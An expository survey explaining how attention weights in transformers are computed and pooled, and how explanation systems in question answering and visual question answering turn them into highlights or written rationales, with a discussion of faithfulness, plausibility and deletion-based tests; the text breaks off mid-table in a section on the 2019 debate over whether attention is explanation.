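# From attention scores to written rationales in question answering

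## What attention scores and written rationales are

A question-answering system answers questions written in ordinary language. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection of documents and passes the best-matching passages, together with the question, to a language model. This model, called the reader, turns the passages into an answer. The system can also output numbers that indicate how strongly each word or passage counted in the computation, and a rationale, which is a free-form written explanation of the answer. Some systems use the numbers to produce the rationale, which raises the question of whether the rationale accurately describes what the answer depended on.

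*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model is asked where Newport County A.F.C., a football club in Newport, Wales, has its headquarters. Without any passages, the model answers "Newport". The researchers then supply two passages, one saying that the company World Wrestling Entertainment has its headquarters in Santiago, Chile, and the other that the club has its headquarters in Ankara, Turkey. Both passages are deliberately false, so that an answer of "Ankara" could hardly have come from the model's training data. Suppose the model answers "Ankara" and adds this rationale: "The passage about Newport County places the club's headquarters in Ankara." The user now has an answer and a reason for it, and the model has also computed a very large number of attention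 weights.

### How attention works

Attention is a way of mixing information between positions in a text. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) surveyed its variants in *Attention in Natural Language Processing* and described a core that nearly all of them share. A comparison produces raw scores, a normalising function turns them into weights, and the weights are used to compute a weighted sum. Current language models use the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that proposed the transformer network.

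A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("word" is close enough for most purposes). For each position it holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From this vector it computes three more, multiplying by matrices that training has fixed: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the model compares that position's query q with the key k of every position it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length d gives the raw score for position j:

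sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function then turns the raw scores of all n positions into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one position sum to 1. The step outputs the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. They divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and the softmax hardly responds to training when its inputs are large.

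For example, suppose the model is about to produce the first word of its answer, and three words in the club passage have raw scores of 2 ("Ankara"), 1 ("headquarters") and 0 ("professional"). The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A word whose raw score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, whatever the two scores are.

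The weights are relative. Adding a fourth word with a raw score of 2 lowers the weight of "Ankara" from 0.67 to 0.40, although the raw score of "Ankara" stays the same. A high weight may mean that a word matched the query well, or only that the other words matched it worse. A word with a high weight can also have little effect on the result, because the weight multiplies a value vector. If the entries of that vector are close to zero, even a weight of 0.67 adds almost nothing.

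Each attention head performs one such calculation. A model runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights, and stacks them in layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves and eight heads in each attention block, for a total of 144 heads. Current models have far more. "The attention on Ankara" can therefore refer to many different weights, and somebody has to decide which heads, which layers and which position's weights to use. Earlier layers also mix information between positions, so by the later layers the vector at the position of "Ankara" carries information from its neighbours, and a weight on that position is not purely a weight on that word.

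The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, so the weights directly connect the answer being written to the words of the source. The reader that Izacard and Grave describe in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) uses cross-attention. Its encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder then attends over all the passages jointly.

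Many current language models have only a decoder. The instructions, passages and question form one prompt, and the model continues it with the answer. All the attention is self-attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The closest equivalent to cross-attention is the set of weights from a late position back to the passage words. *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its output from there. The softmax at that position covers the entire prompt, including the instructions, so the weights on the passages sum to less than 1. Some authors also call these weights cross-attention, even though only one sequence is involved.

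### From word weights to a passage score

A user who wants to know which passage mattered needs one number per passage. The retriever gives each passage a score, which in Izacard and Grave's system is the scaled dot product of a question vector and a passage vector. But the retriever computes this score before the reader has produced anything, so it cannot show how the reader used the passage. A score that might show this has to come from inside the reader, for instance from pooling the attention weights over the passage's words.

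The method of pooling word weights into a passage score can change the ranking. Suppose passage A has two words weighted 0.15 each and passage B has four weighted 0.10 each. B ranks higher by sum (0.40 against 0.30), but A ranks higher by mean (0.15 against 0.10). Neither ranking is clearly the correct one. The sum is the passage's total share of the weighted mix, which may really be larger for a long passage. The mean measures how concentrated the attention is, which is closer to what one wants when looking for the most relevant passage.

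Summing attention over a document's words creates a problem for relevance ranking, because raw attention is also high on tokens such as punctuation marks. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) therefore corrects the scores before summing them, by running the model a second time with the empty query "N/A" and subtracting the resulting scores. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) collected over 4,000 cases in which the correct document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With attention from Llama-3.1 8B summed over words and all heads, the short correct document outscored the long irrelevant one in only 31.25% of cases. The "N/A" correction raised this to 59.09%. Using just eight heads, selected for telling relevant documents from distractors, gave 57.89% without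 the correction and 69.32% with it. In these cases, the choice of heads therefore matters about as much as the correction.

Averaging has the opposite fault. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) covers the related problem of identifying which training documents shaped a model's output. Its scores do not come from attention, but the same arithmetic applies. When the test collection included decoys only 12 tokens long, averaging over whole documents scored 0.18 at best, while one kind of sum reached 0.85 and 0.99 with the two methods compared. A compromise is to average only the few highest-scoring words in each document, which removes the dependence on length as long as every document has at least that many words.

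The choice of how to combine scores over words matters much less when the candidates are of similar length. Izacard and Grave cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and average the raw scores from before the softmax over words, heads and layers, so their passage scores are not strictly averages of attention weights. They then trained a retriever to imitate these passage scores and counted how often at least one of its top 20 passages contained the correct answer. The figure was 76.4% with the mean over words and 72.5% with the maximum. Changing how they pooled over heads or layers lowered it by a point or less. Song and colleagues, who rank database columns instead of passages, also take the mean over words by default, so that columns with long names gain no advantage. They use a single head in a single layer because they found no consistent gain from averaging over several.

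All of these tests grade a score by whether it ranks the right item first. That is evidence about relevance, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer depended on the item. This gap is clear in Song and colleagues' method, which prompts the model to copy out one relevant column and reads the attention before the model has produced any text. Tran and colleagues used only models with openly available weights because the method needs access to the attention inside the model, which people who can obtain only text from a model don't have.

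### Highlights and rationales

Attention is one source of attribution scores, which estimate how much a piece of input contributed to an output. Sun and colleagues list two other common sources. One can mask a word and measure how far the probability of the answer falls, or compute the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the word's vector. Systems usually show people these scores by highlighting the words or spans that score highest. Galassi and colleagues reproduce an example in which a hotel review appears three times, once each for location, cleanliness and service, with the words coloured according to attention.

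A highlight can contain only what is in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) illustrates this limit with an example from a dataset of sentence pairs. One sentence describes a white race dog running on the track, the other describes it running around its yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The contradiction depends on that fact, which neither sentence states. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) gives this as a reason for studying free text, which can mention background knowledge that the model used but the input lacks.

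Highlights also express relations poorly. In the Newport County case, a highlight might mark "headquarters" and "Ankara", but it cannot express that the Santiago passage is irrelevant because it concerns a different organisation. A rationale can do so in one clause. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes variants that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases, one from each part of the input. These recover some of the missing structure but do not name the relation between the two members of a pair.

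A highlight marks exact words and shows how strongly each is weighted. It can rank every word of a passage, which no readable paragraph does. It can mark the wrong words but, unlike a rationale, cannot contain an invented fact. Highlights can also be tested more directly, because an experimenter can delete the highlighted words from the input and run the model again. A rationale, as Sun points out, is not part of the input, so there is nothing to delete, and tests of rationales have to be less direct.

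In older work, "rationale" often means a highlight. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses the word for short phrases that a system extracts from its input. A full sentence is not always a free-form rationale either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) inserts the highest-scoring sentences into a fixed template that begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The result is a highlight in sentence form, because the scores determine its entire content. The paper compares this with explanations that the model composes itself when prompted to explain its answer afterwards or to reason step by step before answering.

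### Dependence, support and faithfulness

Suppose a system displays the answer "Ankara", a high score for the club passage, and a rationale that cites that passage. This display involves three relations, and any one of them can fail while the others hold, although a user is likely to take it all as one piece of information.

An answer depends on a piece of input if removing or altering that piece would change the answer. One test is to delete the club passage and see whether the model goes back to "Newport". Another is to change "Ankara" to "Calgary" in the passage and see whether the answer changes too. Attention scores reflect dependence to the extent that high-scoring pieces are the ones that make a difference in such tests, and researchers have long disputed whether attention weights do this at all. However, if two passages both put the headquarters in Ankara, deleting either one may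 not change the answer, and only deleting both would reveal the dependence.

A written rationale may not reflect the attention score. For example, pooled attention might rank the Santiago passage first while the rationale cites the club passage. This can happen even when the system feeds the score into the module that writes the rationale, because that module may not use all of its input. If the score is misleading about the model, a rationale that accurately reports it is misleading too.

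A document supports a claim in a rationale if it states or implies the claim, whether or not the model used the document. A reader can check this by comparing the document with the rationale, without running the model. A document can contain the correct answer without supporting it. Izacard and Grave give the example of the question of where Ada Lovelace was born, paired with a sentence stating that she died in London in 1852. The sentence contains the correct answer, "London", but does not state or imply that she was born there.

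An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model's answer depended on. If an attention score reflects that dependence and a rationale reflects the score, the rationale is faithful. But a faithful rationale need not reflect the score, since it might cite the right passage even though the score favoured the wrong one. A rationale can also be unfaithful even when the document supports it. Suppose we replace the false club passage with a true one that puts the headquarters in Newport. The model answers "Newport" and correctly explains that the passage places the club's headquarters there. But the model gave the same answer without any passages. If it would still do so after we delete or alter this one, the answer came from what the model had learned in training, and the rationale is unfaithful.

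Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this pattern post-rationalisation. They also warn that other authors use "answer faithfulness" to mean support, so a high faithfulness score in the RAG literature may contain no information about the model's computation. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. There is some reason to keep these two conditions separate. If a model took "London" from the sentence about Lovelace's death and said so, it would give a bad reason for its answer but describe its own behaviour correctly.

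### Plausibility and overlap metrics

Plausibility is how convincing and understandable people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility. If people could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and fails on some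 input. A single counterexample therefore proves less than it may seem to, and it is more useful to ask how often, and on which kinds of input, an explanation is reliable.

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use overlap metrics, which automatically score how similar a generated text is to one a person wrote. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the human text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model, so synonyms count as partial matches. At best, these metrics approximate plausibility. If the human text is "The club has its headquarters in Ankara" and the system writes "The club has its headquarters in Calgary", six of the seven words match, giving a single-word BLEU score of 0.86, but the word that differs is the answer.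 Even a perfect score would show only that the system wrote the same text as a person who was explaining the correct answer and typically didn't know what the model had done.

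## Systems that hand one module's attention to an explanation module

Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups built systems in which one module answers a question or takes an action and a second module explains the answer or action in writing. The second module receives the first module's attention weights, or the parts of the input that the first module weighted or selected. The groups hoped that an explainer working from the same evidence as the answering module would be less likely to invent a reason. Most of this work used images. The earliest systems wrote their explanations with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and which transformers have since largely replaced.

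### Strong and weak alignment

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for driving. Its controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. The controller divides each frame into a grid of 240 regions, computes an attention weight for each, and passes the weighted sum of the regions' vectors to the layers that make the prediction. A separate explainer writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is driving forward "because there are no other cars in its lane". The training sentences came from people who watched 6,984 videos of human driving and explained each action as a driving instructor might.

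The researchers compared three explainers. The strongly aligned explainer receives the weighted sums over regions that the controller has already computed, one for each moment of the clip, instead of computing its own attention over regions. It selects only which moments to draw on for each word. The weakly aligned explainer computes its own attention over regions, and training penalises it for differing from the controller. The unaligned explainer also computes its own attention, but without the penalty. All three also receive the predicted acceleration and change of course, so even the unaligned explainer has information about what the controller did.

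The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights departs from another. If cᵢ is the controller's weight on region i and eᵢ is the explainer's, the divergence for one frame is

D = c₁ ln(c₁/e₁) + c₂ ln(c₂/e₂) + … + cₙ ln(cₙ/eₙ)

The training loss includes the sum of D over all frames, multiplied by a constant, which was 10 in the reported results.

Suppose a frame has only three regions, a traffic light, a car ahead and the pavement, and the controller's weights on them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An explainer with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027. An explainer that mostly attends to the pavement, with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, has a divergence of 1.362 + 0 − 0.195 = 1.167, about 43 times as large. Identical weights give zero. Each term is multiplied by the controller's weight, so the divergence increases most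 when the explainer neglects a region that the controller weighted heavily.

Kim and colleagues scored the explanations with CIDEr-D, an overlap metric that gives more credit for phrases rare in the dataset, and asked people whether the explanations were correct. Some of their controllers had an extra training term that concentrated attention on a few regions.

| Explainer | CIDEr-D, ordinary controller | CIDEr-D, controller with concentrated attention | Rated correct by people |
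|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 61.99 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The aligned explainers score higher on overlap, but much of their lead comes from the concentrated attention. With the ordinary controller, strong alignment gains a quarter of a point and weak alignment about two. The three explainers got similar human ratings. Judges rated explanations for 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. The percentages correspond to 160, 156 and 165 clips, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The human comparison also used the concentrated controller for the aligned explainers only. Concentrating the attention made the controller less accurate. Its average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared at the setting used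 here, and to 5.02 at the strongest setting.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment does worst with human judges because the controller also attends to places where something important could be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand. An explainer that must use those regions then has to describe a place with nothing in it.

Both measures concern plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the reference sentences are an observer's account of a human driver. The paper's most relevant evidence on faithfulness is a single clip in which the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one, which had not attended to that vehicle, wrote that the car was turning right.

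Strong alignment guarantees that all the visual information behind the sentence has passed through the controller's weighted sum. This constrains what the explainer receives, but not what it writes. If a traffic light dominates the sum and the controller predicts braking, the explainer can write that the light is red, that a pedestrian is crossing or that traffic is heavy, since all three are common reasons for braking in its training sentences. The restriction on the input is also soft, because a softmax never gives a region a weight of exactly zero. Weak alignment guarantees even less, because the penalty applies only during training and the two sets of weights may diverge on a new clip.

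Any fault in the controller's attention also carries over to both forms of alignment. Kim and colleagues write that regions with high attention may have no causal effect on the controller. In an earlier driving system, a filter that kept only regions with such an effect removed about 60% of the highly attended pixels. Kim and colleagues left adding this filter to future work. The experiments on text in the next section raise the same doubt about attention over words.

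### Discarding training explanations that do not fit the model

The driving explainer learned from sentences that described someone else's reasons rather than the model's. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, tried to correct this by discarding human explanations that did not match the model's basis for its answer. Their system answers questions about photographs. It first divides the image into fewer than 80 objects, and an answering module attends over them. The researchers then freeze this module and train an explainer that receives the attended object vectors, combined with the question and the answer.

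The system decides which human explanations to keep using Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients how much each part of an image contributed to an output. It applies Grad-CAM to both the answer and the explanation, which gives two lists with one number per object. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The explainer trains only on explanations that score at least 0.3.

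Suppose the answer "surfing" gives the surfer a weight of 0.9 and the wave 0.1. An explanation that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.99 and stays in the training set. One that gives the surfer 0.1 and the wave 0.9 has a similarity of 0.22 and is removed, even though it may be a good explanation. By the end of training, about 30% of the human explanations had failed to match the objects behind the answer. Wu and Mooney note that those explanations may be at fault, or the explainer may not have learned to connect the words to the right objects.

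A second component, the source identifier, outputs two weights for each word: one for the image and one for the preceding text. It learns from automatically generated labels. A word is labelled as visual if its word vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of the name of some object in the image. To link words to objects, the system takes every common noun with an image weight above 0.5 and finds the object with the highest attention weight when the explainer wrote that noun. If that attention weight exceeds 0.2, the noun and the object appear in the same colour. The attention threshold is lower because the segmentation sometimes duplicates an object, which splits the attention between the copies.

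The ablations separate the effect of filtering from that of having less training data. CIDEr is closely related to CIDEr-D. The last two columns measure faithfulness.

| Training explanations | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Grad-CAM similarity | LIME match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29,000, no source identifier | 23.5 | 81.2 | – | – |
| All 29,000 | 24.4 | 88.8 | – | – |
| 15,000 at random | 24.1 | 83.4 | 0.38 | 0.601 |
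| 15,000 after filtering | 24.7 | 85.1 | 0.45 | 0.651 |
| 15,000 after filtering, with alignment loss | 25.1 | 86.7 | 0.56 | 0.705 |

The filtered set scores higher than a random set of the same size on every measure. Compared with the unfiltered set, it has a slightly higher BLEU-4 but a lower CIDEr. Filtering therefore doesn't clearly produce more human-like text than using all the data, so any argument for it has to be based on faithfulness.

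The Grad-CAM column is weak evidence for that, because the system in the last row was trained with an alignment loss equal to 1 minus this similarity, and training usually improves the quantity it targets. The LIME column is better evidence because LIME is a separate method that tests the answering module by intervention. For each question, Wu and Mooney blanked out random sets of objects 256 times and fitted a simple linear model of the effect on the answer. They then compared the objects that mattered most with the objects linked to words in the explanation. The figures in the table are for the two most influential objects, and the systems rank in the same order when the top three objects are used. An object gets partial credit if it resembles a linked one, so a match of 0.705 does not mean that the explanation named 70% of the influential objects.

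Even a perfect match would cover only part of the sentence. The system linked an average of 1.6 words per explanation, and it can link only nouns. In "the man is riding a wave on a surfboard", it can't link "riding", so it misses the relation between the man and the board, which is what the sentence adds to a highlight. Crowd workers looked at 1,000 correctly answered questions and judged whether the coloured regions supported the answer and whether the links were right. About 70% of their judgements were positive, but they were not asked whether the remaining words were true.

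### Explanations without training examples

Another way to avoid learning other people's reasons is to use no example explanations at all. Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, took their wording from a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in an image and the relations between them. The images came from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have also described many regions in short phrases, each with a box around its region. The system ranks these phrases by a product of four factors:

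score = attention inside the box × language-model score × √(length of the phrase) × 1/log(area of the box)

The first factor adds up the answering model's attention within the box. The second estimates how well the phrase fits the question and answer. The system displays the best phrases after the words "The picture shows:".

The last factor is meant to favour tight boxes but only weakly corrects for size. If attention is spread evenly, a box of 10,000 pixels receives ten times as much as a box of 1,000, while the logarithm of its area is only a third larger. Total attention favours large boxes just as it favours long passages.

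For a question about why a woman is holding a racket, with the answer "to hit the ball", the top five phrases included "a woman hitting a tennis ball". When the researchers removed the attention factor, the list began with "a tennis ball", "a yellow tennis ball" and "a small tennis ball". Four members of the research group rated explanations for about 220 questions without knowing which version had produced them. They rated the version with attention higher on 52% of questions, lower on 28% and the same on 20%.

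This internal study of relevance was small, but the comparison is useful because only the attention factor differed. It suggests that attention helped pick out phrases that people find relevant to the answer. The wording is also safer than free text, since every phrase is a human description of the image. However, the system doesn't explain why the phrase supports the answer. "The picture shows: a woman hitting a tennis ball" only describes the picture, and the reader has to work out the connection. Without region descriptions, the system strings objects and relations together. For a photograph of a dining room, it listed a chair with a leg, food in a bag and a crumb on a plate.

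### Selecting words and sentences

Text systems can select words or sentences where the image systems select regions, and they can also write the rationale before predicting the answer instead of after. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this, called RExC. It first selects words from the input. A commonsense model then generates short statements about these words, and a second selector keeps the relevant ones. A language model writes the rationale from those statements and the input, and a final layer predicts the answer from the input and the language model's internal vectors for the rationale. In one example, the system selects "boredom" and "music" among other words, generates the statement that music alleviates boredom, and writes that music can alleviate boredom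 when you are at home alone. It then predicts the answer "listen to music".

The selectors are learned gates, not attention weights. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1, and a word is selected only if its gate is exactly 1. Training uses human rationales and correct answers but needs no human highlights.

Human judges rated 250 rationales per system and dataset on whether they justified the answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the word selector lowered the rating from 87.4 to 66.7 on commonsense questions and from 94.9 to 83.4 on inference between sentences. Removing only the statement selector lowered it by about two points on each. Accuracy fell far less without the word selector, from 83.6% to 81.4% on commonsense questions and from 92.9% to 92.3% on inference. Word selection was therefore important for a convincing rationale on these two tasks but had little effect on accuracy.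 Accuracy fell more on a set of questions about images, from 79.5% to 74.5%.

Majumder and colleagues also tested the selected words by deleting them from the commonsense questions and retraining the system. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, compared with 10 when they deleted random words. Keeping only the selected words lowered accuracy by 5 points, compared with 54 for random words. Because the system was retrained, these large differences show that the selected words contain most of the information needed for the task, but not that the original system used them. It could have relied on other words, since both the rationale writer and the final layer also receive the full input. The researchers ran two further tests on the rationales, which checked whether changes to the input affected the answer and rationale together. RExC passed both, but the researchers describe the tests as necessary,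 not sufficient, conditions for faithfulness.

One variant of RExC learns from answers alone and displays the selected statements as its explanation. On commonsense questions, its BERTScore was 38.1, below the 52.0 of WT5, an earlier system trained on human explanations. Yet people rated the RExC variant's explanations higher, at 83.4 against 73.0. An overlap metric such as BERTScore can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order, even on plausibility.

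*FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) prevents a model from inventing text in its explanations by having it select sentences from the document. Earlier researchers had found that models writing freely would justify the answer "no" by writing "There is no dog in the image" about a picture of a dog. FiD-Ex puts a numbered marker in front of each sentence of the document, and the model outputs markers instead of explanation text. For the question of whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world, it outputs "False" followed by the markers S2 and S3, and the system prints those two sentences. FiD-Ex uses the reader design of Izacard and Grave, which processes a long document in separate chunks.

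The markers also improved the selection of evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, agreement with the words that people had marked as evidence was 83.4 out of 100 with markers, compared with 70.7 for a model that wrote the sentences out. On yes/no questions about long Wikipedia passages, agreement rose from 47.0 to 51.1, and to 58.3 when the model received ten chunks instead of one. Two of 50 sampled imperfect outputs still contained markers for sentences that did not exist.

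FiD-Ex does not pass attention to an explanation module. It writes the answer before the sentence markers, so the markers cannot have influenced the answer. Lakhotia and colleagues say that tests of causal faithfulness do not apply to their system, since its purpose is to give users supporting evidence for checking the answer.

*Diversify, Rationalize, and Combine* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) again uses attention to select sentences. The system answers questions about images with a language model that cannot process images. It first produces three texts: a set of captions, one sentence of background knowledge, and a longer passage of background knowledge. Each text leads to one candidate answer. For each candidate, the system also picks the sentence that contributed most to it, which the researchers call a mechanistic rationale. In a second call, the language model receives the candidates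 with their rationales and chooses among them.

The contribution of word i to one word of the answer is

rᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ max(0, ∂p/∂aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾) · aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾

where aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention weight on word i in head h, p is the probability of the answer word, and H is the number of heads. The gradient ∂p/∂aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ measures how fast p would rise if that weight rose. If two words both have a weight of 0.3, but the gradient is 0.5 for one and negative for the other, their contributions in that head are 0.15 and 0. This removes one fault of raw attention, which counts a word even when more attention to it would make the answer less likely.

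The system then applies a softmax to these numbers and sums the results, first over the words of the answer and then over each sentence. When the contributions are small, the softmax can hide much of the difference between them, because their exponentials are all close to 1 and the sum mostly counts words. For example, ten words with a contribution of 0.1 each add up to 11.05 before normalisation, while twelve words with no contribution add up to 12, so the longer sentence scores higher.

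Li and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compare the selected sentence with a random one from the same text. Both conditions also included a rationale that the model had written itself. On the 5,046 test questions of OK-VQA, the system scored 49.2 with the selected sentence and 48.7 with the random one. On the 1,100 questions of a related set, it scored 47.5 and 46.6, a gap of about ten questions. The random sentence is a good control, but it measures whether a sentence helps the second call to choose. The sentence needs to be relevant for that, and it matters little whether the first answer depended on it. For the candidate based on a single sentence of background knowledge, there is nothing to select.

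### Document images

In 2025 and 2026, two groups applied related ideas to scanned pages, but they blocked out everything but the evidence instead of only weighting it. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) describes one such system, EaGERS. Before answering, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes both images and text, writes a rationale describing where on the page the answer can be found. The system divides the page into a grid, and three other models measure how similar each cell is to the rationale. The system keeps the 30% of cells with the most votes visible and blacks out the rest. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answers the question from the masked page, without access to the rationale.

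On DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents, the model alone answered 71.17% of questions exactly right. EaGERS with a grid of 50 cells reached 66.67%, or 74.50% with the visible area enlarged by a 15% margin. The margin probably helps because an answer on the border between two cells may otherwise be cut in half. The average time per question rose from 7.2 to 17.5 seconds.

This guarantee is stronger than the driving system's. Nothing under the black cells can have influenced the second answer, so the answer comes from the visible cells or from what the model learned in training. But only a similarity score links the rationale to those cells. A rationale might point to the table at the bottom while the similarity models also keep the header, which contains the answer. The model would then answer correctly, but the rationale would be wrong about where the answer came from.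 Hormazábal and colleagues warn that the rationales sometimes refer to the wrong area, but they had not yet measured how often and left a user study to future work.

Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, dropped the written rationale. Their model, CoExVQA, first predicts a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question, which it learns to do by imitating the relevance scores of a document retriever called ColPali. It then uses the heatmap to rescale its internal vectors for the page, and predicts a rectangle around the answer from the rescaled vectors. Finally, it crops the page to the rectangle, processes the crop from scratch and writes the answer from it.

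Answering from only a cropped part of the page lowers accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that allows for small spelling errors, CoExVQA scored 0.43 on DocVQA, while the model it builds on scored 0.77. On a dataset about six times as large, the scores were 0.78 and 0.92. Most of the loss seems to come from cropping the wrong place, because the cropped version scored 0.87 on DocVQA when given the correct rectangles, higher than the original model scored with the whole page.

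Of the two visual explanations, the rectangle limits the model more strictly than the heatmap does, since the final step receives no pixels from outside it. The whole page still influences where the rectangle goes, so the rectangle shows where the model read the answer but not why it read there. Setting the heatmap to zero in the areas where it agreed with ColPali lowered accuracy only from 33.5% to 28.1%. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the page's vectors in those areas were also removed, while removing the vectors elsewhere raised it slightly, to 35.7%. The heatmap therefore marks parts of the page that the model needs, but the model can still use many of them when the heatmap is zero there.

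Indrehus and colleagues also ran a user study with 17 people, 11 of them students. Each participant first judged six answers, four correct and two wrong, while shown the heatmap and rectangle. They accepted the correct answers 88% of the time and the wrong ones 9% of the time. For six further questions, they saw the explanations without the model's answer and answered themselves. They found the correct answer in 88% of cases where the model had been right and in 15% where it had been wrong, and their confidence dropped from 6.4 to 3.35 on a seven-point scale.

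These numbers are encouraging for the rectangle as an aid to checking answers. But participants could also read the page, and no comparison group worked without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations added. The results for wrong answers come from only two examples in each part. Participants agreed that the rectangle helped them verify answers (6 out of 7) but were lukewarm on whether the heatmap matched where they would have looked (3.71). They also tended to agree that it sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions (5.29).

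## Experiments that remove the text a model attended to

An explanation module that uses attention weights can report what an answer depended on only if the model gave high weights to that text. One way to check is to delete the highly weighted text, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers usually report two measures. Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the answer changes after the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the share in which the answer stays the same after the experimenter deletes all the other words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses these versions and averages each measure over different numbers of deleted or kept words.

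Suppose a model answers "Ankara", and attention ranks four words of the club passage highest: "headquarters", "Ankara", "County" and "its". We delete the top word, then the top two, three and four. The answer stays the same after the first deletion and changes after the other three, so comprehensiveness is 3/4 = 0.75. Next we keep only the top one, two, three or four words. If the model answers "Ankara" only when we keep at least three, sufficiency is 2/4 = 0.5. Other researchers measure how far the answer's probability falls, which also detects effects too small to change the answer.

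Both measures depend on how much text the experimenter deletes, since deleting ten words changes more answers than deleting two. Sun and colleagues therefore deleted the same number of words for every method and added a baseline of random words. They tested BERT and BART, two older transformers, on fact-checking and on inference between sentences. Highlighting single words did better on comprehensiveness, while highlighting linked pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency, so the choice of measure can change which explanation looks more faithful. Comprehensiveness also traded off against plausibility, most clearly for the pairs of phrases.

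### The 2019 dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known challenge to using attention as an explanation. In its main models, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, and a single attention step then combines these vectors into a prediction. These models are simpler to interpret than a transformer with hundreds of heads because they have only one set of attention weights.

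They first asked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other attribution scores, one from gradients and one from deleting each word in turn. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Two of their datasets were for question answering. The CNN dataset consists of news articles averaging 761 words, with questions whose answer is a name in the article. The bAbI tasks are short artificial stories with questions whose answer follows from one, two or three facts.

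| Questions | Recurrent model, τ with gradients | Recurrent model, τ with deletion | Averaging model, τ with gradients | Accuracy of recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 100% |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 48% |
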